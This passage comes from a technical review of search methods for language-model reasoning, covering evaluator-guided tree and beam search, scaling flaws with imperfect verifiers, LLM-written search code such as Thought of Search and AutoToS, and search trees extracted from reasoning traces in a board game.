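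Scores from a perfect evaluator don't always guide a search either. On Bird, iterative correction answered 25 questions that tree search did not, even with the perfect evaluator. In 12 of them, tree search chose the wrong partial program from several with equal scores. Such ties can occur early on, when every completion is still wrong and therefore scores 0.

Tree search was also slow. In the simulations it took at least 10 to 20 times as long as the other methods. With real evaluators on Bird, it took 15 to 23 times as long as re-ranking and 3 to 10 times as long as iterative correction. With GPT-3.5 and program runs, tree search averaged 263 seconds per question, iterative correction 50 and re-ranking 18. Most of the extra time went into finishing partial programs so that the evaluator could judge them. Scoring the partial programs directly would have been faster, but the models struggled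 with this in a preliminary test.

### Scores that miss a requirement

Running the programs helped because the evaluators often failed to detect programs that could not run. Chen and colleagues examined 50 pairs of Bird queries that CodeLlama-13B had ranked in the wrong order. In 25 of them, the query it ranked higher could not run. Giving such queries a score of zero raised its accuracy on Bird from 49.4% to 78.8%. On GSM8K, the same check raised it only from 62.2% to 64.5%, presumably because most of the wrong programs there ran normally and printed a wrong number.

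The most extreme failure came from iterative correction on GSM8K with CodeLlama-13B as both generator and evaluator. It solved 10.2% of the problems, compared with 39.4% for greedy decoding. When asked for a corrected program, the model copied the old one and added explanations in English. The explanations raised the score because they shared words with the problem, but they also kept the program from running because they weren't valid Python. Rejecting programs that could not run raised the success rate to 42.2%.

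The evaluator caused only some of the failures. Using the strongest evaluator they had for each of the three tasks, Chen and colleagues found 61 cases in which re-ranking succeeded and tree search did not. In 35 of these, the evaluator scored a wrong program above a correct one. In the other 26, tree search stopped before it had found a correct program. Iterative correction had 37 such failures on Spider, and in 15 of them it found the correct query but then replaced it with a wrong one that scored higher.

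A score can also fail to account for a limit on money or time, which can't be checked from the current situation alone. A taxi ride may be sensible for a traveler with $200 left and impossible for one with $30 left, but an evaluator given only the traveler's location can't distinguish the two cases. The program can include the remaining budget in the state, subtract the price of each action, keep separate estimates for different remaining amounts, and end a branch when the amount falls below zero. This enforces the limit as long as the prices are right, but the evaluator can still misjudge which affordable plan is best.

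### More candidates on mathematics problems

Chen and colleagues varied the evaluator's accuracy. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, varied the size of the search. Their generators were two fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters, Mistral and DeepSeekMath. They trained two kinds of evaluator:

- An outcome-supervised value model estimates the probability that a partial solution will lead to the correct answer.
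- A process reward model estimates whether the latest step is correct.

Yu and colleagues compared a beam search of width b, which generated eight candidates from each state it kept, with b independent chains of thought. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution was correct.

On GSM8K, search guided by the process reward model led repeated sampling by more than 20 percentage points with a single path, but it was behind at 16 paths and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook search guided by the outcome model at only 4 paths and led by about 20 points at 32.

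MATH sorts its problems into five levels, with level 5 the hardest. For DeepSeekMath, the table shows guided search's coverage minus that of repeated sampling, in percentage points. For the last two rows, the training problems came only from other levels.

| Problems | Outcome model, 1 path | Outcome model, 32 paths | Process model, 1 path | Process model, 32 paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
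| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, not trained on | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, not trained on | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Wide searches generally fell further behind on hard problems, where few chains succeed and search is meant to help most. They usually did even worse on problems unlike those in the evaluator's training data, as many real tasks would be. Yu and colleagues suspect that noisy labels in the process model's training data contributed to its weaker results.

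The comparison favors search in one respect, because it counts only finished solutions. The search generates eight candidates for each state it keeps, so it produces roughly eight times as much text as the same number of chains. Comparing a one-path search with eight chains would be fairer and would probably reduce the search's early lead. At 32 paths, the search fell behind the chains despite generating far more text.

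The comparison favors repeated sampling in another respect, because coverage increases with variety and 32 independent chains vary more than 32 paths that share early steps. Coverage equals the success rate only when a goal test can identify the correct solution. Without such a test, the program must choose a single answer, and these curves don't show which method would choose better. When Wang, Song and colleagues required one answer from each method, beam search did about as well on MATH as ten scored chains.

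### Pruning or the final choice

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any of the finished solutions is correct, so a bad final choice can't explain the decline. When a problem goes unsolved, either the generator never proposed a useful step or the evaluator pruned every useful one.

Yu and colleagues examined failed searches that used the outcome model to choose which 8 of 64 candidates to keep at each step. They continued each partial solution 4 times for GSM8K and 16 times for MATH, and called it valid if any continuation reached the correct answer. In 77% to 89% of the failures, depending on the model and the problems, the search had at some point generated valid candidates and dropped them all.

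This probably overstates how many failures a perfect evaluator would prevent. A partial solution that leads to the right answer once in 16 attempts counts as valid, but a search that kept it might still have failed.

They also gave the evaluators up to 256 candidates for the first step. With more candidates, more problems had at least one valid candidate, but the evaluators benefited little from this and sometimes did worse at keeping a valid one.

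The search improved when the program drew candidates at random, weighted by their scores, instead of always keeping the highest-scored ones. A temperature setting controlled how much the scores mattered. At a temperature of 10, if the scores lie between 0 and 1, the highest-scored candidate is at most 11% more likely to be drawn than the lowest. This almost random choice kept a valid candidate more often than strict ranking did, by 1.6 percentage points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH and 11.2 on each of the two sets of unfamiliar problems.

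This can happen because the search needs to keep only one valid candidate. If a fifth of the 64 candidates are valid, there is a more than 80% chance that eight picked at random include a valid one, while the eight with the highest scores may all contain the same mistake if the evaluator scores it highly. But Yu and colleagues measured individual selection steps, not complete searches. When valid candidates are rare, random choice also fills most of the beam with invalid ones, which could hurt later steps.

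### Evaluator noise and beam width

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, ran the same beam search with a poor evaluator and a better one. The poor evaluator used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model, and gave high scores to reasoning that was likely under the generator itself. The better one was a process reward model trained on step-by-step mathematics. They tested three generators with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including medicine and logic. At width k, the search generated k candidates from each of k states, so a width of 4 gave 16 candidates per step.

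Compared with a single path, a beam of width 4 changed accuracy as follows:

| Generator | Perplexity | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | almost no change | +3.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.4 points | +6.2 points |
| Mistral-7B | −3.9 points | +8.9 points |

With perplexity, the standard error for Llama was 1.3 points at width 1 and 3.4 at width 4, so Llama's drop could be due to chance. Still, perplexity did not help any of the three generators, while the reward model helped all of them.

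Dalal and colleagues explain the difference with a formula. Suppose that one of n candidates is correct and that its true quality exceeds that of the others by Δ. Each score has an independent normal error with standard deviation σ. The highest of the n − 1 wrong scores is then too high by about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)). Search stops being useful when this overestimate exceeds Δ, which happens at about

n = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

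candidates. If Δ equals σ, the limit is between two and three candidates. If Δ is 2.33 times σ, it is about 16, and at three times σ it is about 91. A modest improvement in the evaluator can therefore allow a much wider search.

The formula is a worst case because it assumes that only one candidate is correct, so every candidate added to the pool is wrong. If each candidate had the same chance of being correct, a larger pool would contain more correct ones and, with these normal errors, the top-scored candidate would be correct more often. Random noise alone would then not make accuracy fall. If the losses with perplexity are real, a likelier explanation is that perplexity favors certain wrong steps, such as fluent text that doesn't follow from the problem.

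The experiments also stopped at width 4, because a single run on one subject at that width took about a week on one processor. With the reward model, all three generators did best at that width, although Mistral's accuracy dipped at width 3. This is compatible with the decline Yu and colleagues found, which in the cases described above appeared at widths of 4 to 16, with 32 to 128 candidates per step. The two experiments also used different baselines. Dalal and colleagues compared search with one chain, so their gains don't show that search would beat using the same reward model to choose among 16 complete chains. Many published results have the same limitation. Wei and colleagues report that Monte Carlo methods routinely gain 10–40% over greedy decoding where solutions are easy to check, but greedy decoding is also a single attempt.

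More search can also do harm when it selects among complete answers, without pruning partial solutions. According to Dalal and colleagues, the earlier paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* showed that choosing the highest-scored of N answers with an imperfect reward model reduces true performance once N passes a critical value. That experiment used a second reward model in place of human judges, so "true performance" meant the second model's score. Dalal and colleagues treat this selection as a beam search with a single level.

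### Judging complete answers

*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) reported the opposite result with complete answers. Its method used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to both generate and evaluate answers, without access to correct answers or exact checks. For each problem, the model generated 200 answers and repeatedly judged each one as correct or incorrect. An answer's score was the average of its judgments. If several answers scored within 0.05 of the best, the model compared them in pairs to choose a winner.

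They tested it on problems from a mathematics competition, AIME, on MATH and on two parts of a collection called LiveBench. The table gives the number of problems solved:

| Method | AIME, 15 problems | MATH, 500 | LiveBench Math, 200 | LiveBench Reasoning, 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 426 | 104 | 63 |
| Majority vote of 200 | 4 | 460 | 118 | 75 |
| Majority vote of 1,000 | 3 | 460 | 120 | 73 |
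| Highest-judged of 200 | 8 | 467 | 135 | 97 |
| o1-preview, one answer | 7 | 428 | 131 | 95 |

Judging beat voting on all four tests and slightly exceeded o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. Each figure comes from one run, so a lead of one AIME problem or two LiveBench problems means little. Judging's 97 to 75 lead over voting on LiveBench Reasoning is more convincing.

The gains required a lot of computation. In the experiments that varied the number of samples, Zhao and colleagues used up to 50 judgments per answer, or 10,000 judging calls for 200 answers to one problem. Accuracy rose most when they increased both the number of answers and the number of judgments, and it had not leveled off at the largest sizes tested.

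Zhao and colleagues looked separately at problems for which at least one sampled answer was correct but a majority vote failed. On these problems, too, the evaluator chose correctly more often as the number of answers grew, even though larger samples give more wrong answers a chance to score highest. The researchers suggest that larger samples are more likely to include a well-written correct answer, which is easier to recognize than one that skips steps. Larger samples also tend to contain more correct answers, any of which could score highest.

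On one AIME problem, judging the answers identified a correct result that a majority vote would have missed. Of 200 answers, 124 gave the result 1, and only one gave the correct result, 601. The correct answer scored 98%, answers of 1 scored 36%, and the highest-scored wrong result, 6, scored 76%.

The model judged answers much better with help. Zhao and colleagues found that models often overlook mistakes unless told where to look. Showing the evaluator two different answers helps because an error may lie where they differ. Rewriting an answer as a formal proof before judging it also helps, because a chain of thought is hard to check, though useful for finding an answer.

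### Partial and complete answers

The results of Yu and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues are compatible, even though more candidates made guided search fall behind in the first experiment and kept improving selection in the second. Zhao and colleagues' method samples repeatedly and then judges the answers. It never prunes a partial answer, so it keeps all the coverage of its 200 samples, which is the ceiling for any method that picks one of them. Yu and colleagues showed that pruning can lower this ceiling, and Zhao and colleagues showed that a good evaluator can come closer to it.

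There is also some evidence that complete answers are easier to judge than partial ones. Yu and colleagues finished each partial solution once and had the same evaluator score the completed version. Using only this score, the program kept a valid candidate more often than when it used the partial solution's score. The improvement was 1.8 percentage points on GSM8K, 1.7 on MATH and 2.5 to 6.0 on the unfamiliar problems. The gain is small, perhaps because one completion is a noisy sign of where a partial solution leads. Chen and colleagues had similar difficulty judging partial programs.

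The theory in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* divides evaluation the same way. Its search ranks partial answers by probabilities estimated from sampled continuations, and an external reward model is available only once an answer is complete.

The experiments differ in too many other ways to show how much of the contrast comes from judging complete answers. Yu and colleagues' evaluators had 7 billion parameters and scored each candidate once, while Zhao and colleagues used a much more capable model and averaged up to 50 judgments. A fair test would give the same evaluator the same budget for both tasks.

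*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) compares searches that score partial solutions with methods that verify complete ones, using similar amounts of compute. In its tree search, the model writes up to 2,048 tokens at a time, and the program drops only the lowest-scored quarter of the partial solutions after each round. Three cuts leave 42% of the original solutions, whereas Yu and colleagues' search keeps one in eight at every step.

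For mathematics problems, a majority vote weighted by score worked better in the paper than returning the highest-scored answer. Weighted voting protects against rare wrong answers with very high scores, because a single answer can't outweigh a large group. It can fail when correct answers are rare. In the AIME example, the 124 wrong answers of 1 would have received a total weight of about 45, compared with 0.98 for the single correct answer.

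Choosing the highest score worked on that problem because none of the 199 wrong answers scored above 76%. It might fail with larger samples, which are more likely to contain a trap, a wrong answer that outscores every correct one.

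## Replacing model judgments with code

Zhao and colleagues avoided pruning by judging only complete answers, but a language model still chose among them. For many puzzles and planning tasks, the rules are short enough to write as a program, so code can replace the model's judgments. *Thought of Search* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the language model write this program once for each type of task. An ordinary search algorithm then uses the program to solve every problem of that type without calling the model again.

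Splitting the work between the language model and code lets each do what it does better. Language models are poor at keeping track of state, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, while small pieces of Python code do it well.

### Two functions for the Game of 24

The search program needs a successor function and a goal test. Katz and colleagues described the Game of 24 to GPT-4 in a few sentences and asked for Python code for each. One pair of replies works like this:

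```
successors(state):
    result ← []
    for each pair of numbers a, b in state:
        rest ← state without this pair
        for each value in a + b, a × b, |a − b|, a / b, b / a:
            add (rest + value) to result, unless it needs division by zero
    return result

is_goal(state):
    return true if state holds exactly one number and it equals 24
```

A breadth-first search puts the starting state in a queue and repeatedly takes the first state from it. If the program has seen the same numbers before, it skips the state. Otherwise it runs the goal test and, if the test fails, adds the state's successors to the end of the queue. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, the path to the first solution is:

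| State | How the program reached it | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 9, 10, 13 | Start | Adds 30 states |
| 9, 13, 6 | 10 − 4 = 6, the eighth of the 30 | Adds 15 states |
| 6, 4 | 13 − 9 = 4, the third of the 15 | Adds 10, 24, 2, 1.5 and 0.67 |
| 24 | 6 × 4 = 24 | Stops and returns the path |

The program works through all the states with three numbers, then all those with two (at most 450), before it tests any single number. It never scores or prunes a state. Subtracting 9 from 13 first also leads to 4 and 6, but the program detects the duplicate and expands that state only once. In the beam search of the same game, the same state took up two places in the beam.

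### Soundness, completeness and model calls

A search is sound if every answer it returns is correct. Katz and colleagues examined tree of thoughts, graph of thoughts, RAP, LATS and several other methods and found none of them sound or complete. They are unsound because the model may generate an illegal step, and incomplete because they limit how many steps they try.

An exact check of the finished answer would restore soundness. Katz and colleagues reply that a program able to check a plan could often generate the legal steps too, which would make the model calls unnecessary. This argument holds for Blocksworld, where the same rules can be used to generate steps and check plans. It is less convincing in programming, where tests can reject a wrong program but can't generate possible next lines.

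The paper also estimates how many model calls each method would need to run on whole datasets. The totals assume a branching factor of k = 5, a beam width of b = 5 and N = 10 Monte Carlo iterations. T is the depth.

| Method | Calls per problem | 1,362 Games of 24 (T = 3) | 502 Blocksworld tasks (T = 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 1 | 1,362 | 502 |
| Graph of thoughts | k · T | 20,000 | 40,000 |
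| Tree of thoughts | k · b · T | 102,000 | 201,000 |
| RAP | (k + 1) · N · T | 245,000 | 482,000 |
| LATS | (k + 2) · N · T | 286,000 | 562,000 |
| Thought of Search | none, once the code exists | 2.2 in total | 3.8 in total |

They estimate that running all four of their datasets at GPT-4 Turbo's prices would cost about $14,000 with RAP and $16,000 with LATS. At the same rate per call, tree of thoughts would cost nearly $6,000.

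The abstract of the published version says that the other approaches require hundreds of thousands of calls, but Katz and colleagues projected these numbers rather than measuring them. For Blocksworld, they assumed that every task needs 16 steps, the length of the longest plan. For the Game of 24, they projected 75 calls per game, fewer than the roughly 100 they say Yao and colleagues reported. The exact figures matter little because the alternative needs only two to four calls for a whole dataset.

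Katz and colleagues also calculated that tree of thoughts would explore at most 1.6% of the states in the Game of 24, compared with 27% for their own search, and they name this as a major cause of its lower accuracy. Exploring so few states is a problem when an unreliable evaluator chooses them, but a search with a perfect heuristic would explore even fewer and still succeed.

### Results on four tasks

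Katz and colleagues had GPT-4 write the functions five times for each task. A person who understood the task read the code and reported any errors to the model, and the average number of calls includes these corrections. All five versions of the code solved every dataset:

| Task | Problems | Average calls | Time for the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 1,362 | 2.2 | 1.9 to 6.8 seconds |
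| Mini crosswords | 20 | 3.8 | 5.5 to 346 seconds |
| Blocksworld | 502 | 3.8 | 0.6 to 9.7 seconds |
| PrOntoQA | 4,000 | 2.6 | 2.2 to 2.5 seconds |

A single reply from GPT-4 took about seven seconds at the time, longer than the coded search needed for all the Game of 24 puzzles. On PrOntoQA, RAP answered 94.2% of the questions correctly and gave a correct proof for 78.8%, while the coded search got every answer and every proof right.

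In the crossword experiment, Katz and colleagues gave their program ten possible answers for each clue, always including the correct one, so it only had to find words that fit together. In Yao and colleagues' search, GPT-4 had to generate the words itself. The result therefore doesn't show that code solves crosswords better than that search did. Katz and colleagues acknowledge the difference, but call the model's freedom a mixed blessing because nothing guarantees that it will propose the right word.

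### Tests in place of a person

Cao, Kokel and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Thought of Search*, replaced the person who corrected the code with automatic tests. Their system, AutoToS, checks the model's functions in three stages:

1. It runs the goal test on states with known answers. In the Game of 24, the single number 24 should pass, while 24 and 1 together should fail because one number is left over.
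2. It runs a search on a few example problems and checks each step the successor function produces. The function must finish within a second and leave its input unchanged. A short rule for each task also catches obvious mistakes. In the Game of 24, every successor must have exactly one number fewer than its parent.
3. It checks that the successor function finds known next states. From 6 and 4, for example, these include 24, 2 and −2.

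When a test fails, the program sends the model the failing example and asks it to explain the mistake and rewrite the function. The program calls the model at most 19 times per task.

The third stage would reject the function shown above because it returns 2 but not −2, which makes it incomplete by the strict definition. The function still loses no solutions, because a later step can subtract 2 instead of adding −2.

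Cao and colleagues tested five models on the same four tasks and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing stones onto marked squares. The table gives the average share of problems solved with the model's first code and with code that had passed all the tests:

| Task | GPT-4o, first code | After tests | Calls | GPT-4o-mini, first code | After tests | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 70% | 100% | 3.4 | 26% | 100% | 8.8 |
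| Blocksworld | 100% | 100% | 2.0 | 0% | 83% | 10.0 |
| Mini crosswords | 40% | 100% | 5.8 | 40% | 100% | 9.6 |
| Sokoban | 76% | 93% | 2.2 | 0% | 97% | 6.4 |
| PrOntoQA | 100% | 100% | 2.6 | 49% | 100% | 4.8 |

The averages after testing exclude trials in which the model never produced code that passed. Even so, a small model's average with good tests was close to a large model's.

Passing the tests doesn't prove that the code is right. In one Sokoban trial without the short rule from the second stage, Llama 3.1 70B wrote a function that checked for walls but not for other stones. The code passed every test, but it let the search push stones onto each other and solved none of the problems. In Blocksworld, several models wrote code that didn't check that the robot's hand was empty. Picking up a second block then made the first one disappear, but only some of the problems exposed the mistake.

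The tests therefore stand in for what the code should do, as the score stands in for the objective in a tree search, and the system accepts the first code that passes them. Divergence between the tests and the intended behavior is easier to control here because the model makes only a few attempts and because Cao and colleagues validated every finished plan separately. For Blocksworld and Sokoban, the validator used an existing formal description of the rules, which many new tasks lack.

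### Policies and heuristics written by a model

Breadth-first search explores in every direction, so it becomes slow on large problems. A model can also write code that guides the program toward the goal. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (Chen, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of such code. A policy takes a state and returns the next action, without any search. A value function estimates how far a state is from the goal, and a best-first search uses that estimate as a heuristic.

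A simple policy for Blocksworld is to put every block on the table and then build the towers from the bottom up. This moves each block at most twice.

The researchers tested the code on ten types of problem, with 90 problems of each type and a limit of 30 minutes per problem. The rules were already available in PDDL, a standard language for describing planning tasks. For each type, the models wrote several programs, and the researchers kept the one that did best on ten small problems.

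| Method | Complete | Solved, of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Search with the FF planner's heuristic | Yes | 430 |
| LAMA, a leading general planner | Yes | 557 |
| Search with a model-written value function | Yes | 397 |
| Search with a model-written value function and policy | Yes | 424 |
| Model-written policy alone | No | 563 |
| Policy alone or with search, chosen on the small problems | No | 630 |

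All these methods are sound because the program allows only legal actions and returns a plan only after reaching the goal. If a policy suggests an illegal action, the program picks a random legal one instead.

Chen, Zenn and colleagues conclude that soundness is important and completeness is not always necessary. Their results support only the claim about completeness, since they tested no unsound method. Completeness helped less because it guarantees a plan eventually, but not within 30 minutes. For the claim about soundness, they cite earlier studies in which models that wrote plans directly failed on problems that are trivial for ordinary planners.

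On each type of problem, the policies either worked or failed almost entirely. They solved all 90 problems in six of the ten types and none in two others, Sokoban and a floor-painting task. On some delivery problems, the plan cost was up to 100 times that of LAMA's plans, partly because the policy sometimes chose random actions that undid earlier ones.

Other work supports using model-written heuristics. *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025) reports that these heuristics solved more tasks than FF's heuristic, even though they ran in a slow Python planner and FF's ran in fast C++. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) combines model-written heuristics with coded successor functions, which also cover tasks that are hard to describe in PDDL.

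A mistake in a heuristic does less harm here than a wrong label does in tree-of-thought search. Chen, Zenn and colleagues replace any estimate of "impossible" with a large number, so the search postpones the state instead of dropping it. The search may take longer or return a longer plan, but it can't return an illegal one. Guaranteeing the shortest plan requires an admissible heuristic, so *LeanPlan* (2026) pairs model-written heuristics with proofs of admissibility.

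### The state space remains

Moving the rules into code removes the cost that grows fastest in practice. The number of model calls no longer depends on the depth of the plan or the number of problems. The search program still has to deal with every state that its method can't rule out, however, and Katz and colleagues tested mostly small problems. Their Blocksworld tasks had four or five blocks:

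| Blocks | Possible states |
|---|---|
| 4 | 125 |
| 5 | 866 |
| 10 | about 105 million |
| 15 | about 119 trillion |

The first two counts are theirs, and the other two use the same counting method. Their fastest code expanded about 90,000 states per second. At that rate, expanding every state would take about 20 minutes for ten blocks and about 40 years for fifteen, and the computer would run out of memory long before then.

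Computing time on an ordinary processor is cheap, so a coded search can expand far more states than a model could evaluate. Katz and colleagues estimate that calling GPT-4 for each state in their small Blocksworld tasks would have taken about 14 days and cost over $1,000. But exponential growth in the number of states eventually cancels this advantage. Cao and colleagues deliberately left out large problems that would need a heuristic, so their results don't show how far the method scales. The policies do scale on the types of task for which the model found a general procedure.

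### Exact answers to the wrong question

Coded search also removes several forms of divergence from the objective. Blind search doesn't score states, so it can't rank a bad one above a good one, and it prunes only duplicates. It returns a state only if the goal test accepts it, and that test matches the objective if the code expresses the task correctly.

If the code misstates the task, the search solves the misstated version exactly. Suppose the model omits the school's noon limit when it writes the successor function for the technician's task. Breadth-first search finds a plan with the fewest steps that the code allows, so it will break the limit whenever doing so saves a step. An evaluator that applied the limit inconsistently might reject some of these plans, but the faulty code accepts them all.

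Even the short goal test for the Game of 24 contains such an error. The numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8 have one solution, 8 / (3 − 8 / 3). Computers usually store fractions with limited precision, so standard Python arithmetic gives 23.99999999999999. The test requires exactly 24, so the search would report that the game has no solution. Katz and colleagues say that one of their 1,362 games is unsolvable. The website ranks the games by how long people take to solve them, which suggests that every game has a solution, so the game they count as unsolvable may well be this one.

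Errors in code are easier to correct than errors in model judgments, because a person can read the code and fix an error once for every later problem. The rounding error, for example, needs a change to one line. An evaluator makes its mistakes across thousands of separate calls, and correcting one doesn't prevent the next.

### Goals that resist code

Suppose a traveler asks for "a relaxed week in Portugal with two small children, good food and something my father will enjoy". Code can check the dates, budget and opening hours, but not whether the week is relaxed. A programmer could limit the plan to two activities a day, but that rule would accept two long museum visits and reject three short stops at a beach. The limit is another proxy for the objective, and the search will satisfy it whether or not the week is relaxed.

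The successor function is also a problem, because a travel plan can continue in countless ways and no function lists every sensible one. Cao and colleagues assume that someone has already decided how to represent a state, that actions have predictable results, and that the program has all the relevant information. None of these assumptions holds for a trip where hotels sell out and the weather changes.

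The main argument for keeping model judgments in the search is that they need no formal description of the task and can use what the model knows about words, places and people. Yao and colleagues pointed out that specialized programs already solved crosswords, and did not claim that their own method was the best way to do so. They used the puzzles to study how a model could search with its own proposals and judgments.

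The drawback is that nothing independent checks the result. Sharon separates evaluation during the search from the goal test at the end, which some earlier descriptions treated as one step. When no program can test the goal, the same model has to perform both and may repeat its errors.

### Mixed designs

Many tasks have some requirements that code can check and others that a model has to judge. For the week in Portugal, code could discard every itinerary that exceeds the budget or schedules a visit after closing time, and a model could compare the rest. A mistake by the model would then make the trip duller but not impossible. The model can still pick a plan that looks better than it is, especially if thousands of itineraries remain.

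RAP already divides the work similarly in Blocksworld, but its model can still predict states incorrectly. Computing each new state with code would remove this source of error.

In LLM-Modulo, which Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues proposed in 2024, the model writes a complete plan, external programs check it, and the model tries again if they report errors. If the checks are sound, any plan that passes all of them is valid. Katz and colleagues object that the proposal doesn't explain where the checks come from when a task has no formal description. They add that the loop may never produce a valid plan, and that limiting the number of rounds would make it stop but wouldn't guarantee that it finds a valid plan whenever one exists.

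A model could write the checks, as it writes the functions in Thought of Search. A checker for finished plans is often easier to write than a successor function because it only has to recognize a valid plan. A system that uses only a checker gives up systematic search and depends on the model to propose a good plan within a few attempts, as in repeated sampling. This approach makes sense when there are too many possible next steps to list but each requirement is easy to test.

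## Search inside the reasoning of newer models

Newer reasoning models are better at proposing whole plans because they do some of the searching in a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, which makes the kinds of chain that end in correct answers more likely.

### Proposing and rejecting in one chain

On the Game of 24 with 4, 9, 10 and 13, a reasoning model might start with 4 + 9 = 13, find that 10, 13 and 13 cannot make 24, go back to the original numbers and try 13 − 9 = 4. A wrong first step made most of GPT-4's chains fail in 2023, but here it would add only a few dozen tokens.

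When a model searches inside its own reasoning, the evaluation of an attempt is a phrase such as "that doesn't work" in the same text, rather than a separate evaluator call as in an external tree search. Untried options are recorded only as remarks earlier in the chain, not in a program's list of open states, so the model may fail to return to one or may try the same thing twice. Rejected attempts stay in the context, where they can influence everything the model writes afterwards, whereas a tree search normally sends the model only the path to the current state.

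The model generates all of this in one long output. The beam search of depth 10 in the earlier cost example generated 23,000 tokens and sent another 112,500 tokens of earlier thoughts as prompts. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, generating a single chain of 23,000 tokens would cost the same $1.15, and no earlier thoughts would have to be resent. But the model would have to generate all 23,000 tokens one after another, while the beam search, with parallel calls, takes only as long as generating about 1,000 tokens of thoughts plus the scores.

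The two kinds of search can also support each other. Wei and colleagues describe systems that run an external tree search and train the model on the best solutions, so that later models rely less on external search.

### Reading search trees out of text

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined what this internal search looks like and whether the models use it. The study used four-in-a-row, a game in which two players take turns placing a piece on any empty square of a 4 × 9 board, and the first to get four in a line wins. The game was chosen because it is much rarer online than chess, so models are less likely to play from memory.

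The study had 27 entries, counting some models twice at different levels of reasoning effort, and every pair played four games. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic release only summaries of their proprietary models' reasoning, so the analysis covered the 9,696 traces from the 14 entries whose full reasoning was available, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B.

GPT-5 turned each trace into a tree by listing every move the model had explicitly considered. The model's candidate moves are at depth 1, the opponent's possible replies at depth 2, and so on. For example, if the model considers two squares, and two possible replies to only the first, the tree has two branches, and the first branch has two children.

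To test the method, a person transcribed 140 traces by hand. GPT-5 produced the same tree for 75% of them, and the other trees typically differed by one node. It was less accurate at greater depths, finding 97% of the nodes at depth 1 and 84% at depth 4. But it added about as many nodes as it missed, so the extraction doesn't seem to make the trees look shallower than they are.

Models that built larger trees won more often. GPT-OSS-120B also won more often at high reasoning effort than at medium, which suggests the extra searching helped, since the model was otherwise the same.

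The trees were shallow, with an average maximum depth of 1.0 to 3.5 moves and a mean of 1.8 across models. When Chen, Li and colleagues used both depth and breadth (the number of candidate first moves) to predict win rates, breadth was a significant predictor (p = 0.0025) and depth was not (p = 0.82). Because there were only 14 entries, and depth and breadth rose together, this doesn't rule out a small benefit from depth.

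### Which nodes decide the move

The researchers then tried to predict each move from the tree. They scored boards with a formula that counts patterns, such as three pieces in a line, and compared four ways of using the scores:

- The full-tree rule scores the last board on each branch and passes the values up, assuming that each side picks its best move.
- The myopic rule scores the board right after the model's own move and ignores everything deeper.
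- The discount rule mixes the two. A board's value is (1 − γ) times its own score plus γ times the value passed up from below.
- The no-tree rule scores every legal move, whether or not the trace mentions it.

Suppose move A leads to a board that scores 5, but the trace also contains a reply that lowers the score to −3. Move B leads to a board that scores 2, which the best reply lowers to 1. The full-tree rule favors B and the myopic rule favors A. With γ = 0.2, the discount rule values A at 3.4 and B at 1.8, so it favors A. With γ = 0.5, the values are 1.0 and 1.5, so it favors B.

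The myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13 entries with enough data. The myopic rule alone was right on 1,236 turns, and the full-tree rule alone was right on 512. The best value of γ was close to zero for every entry. With a more general scoring formula, γ was zero for ten entries and between 0.21 and 0.44 for the other three, so a few models may have made some use of deeper nodes.

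A myopic evaluation can still account for the opponent, since it needs no lookahead to count three opposing pieces in a line with a free fourth square as a threat. Models that gave such threats more weight won more often.

A further experiment edited the traces of three models. The researchers removed some paragraphs, had the model choose again from the remaining text and counted how often its move changed:

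| Text removed | Branch of the chosen move | Largest other branch |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion and whole branch | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| The same, but keeping paragraphs that mention only the model's own next move | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| The same, but also keeping paragraphs that mention only the opponent's replies | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

Removing the conclusion alone changed at most 2.1% of moves. The text about the chosen move matters, but nearly all of its effect comes from the shallowest part. This test may understate the effect of deeper lookahead, because the paragraphs that mention only the model's own move can include verdicts such as "this square looks strong", which the model may have written after analyzing the replies. Deleting the deeper lookahead would then make little difference, even if it had shaped the verdict. The comparison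 of scoring rules doesn't have this problem, and it supports the same conclusion.

People seem to play the game differently. A 2023 study estimated that they look four to six moves ahead, and further as they gain experience. Its tree-search model predicted human moves better than a myopic one. However, Chen, Li and colleagues caution that the two sets of trees were obtained differently. The 2023 study inferred people's trees by fitting a model to their moves, while the language models' trees come from what they wrote. A language model may also work out consequences that it never writes down. The depths of 1.8 and four to six are therefore not on the same scale, and all the results come from one game.

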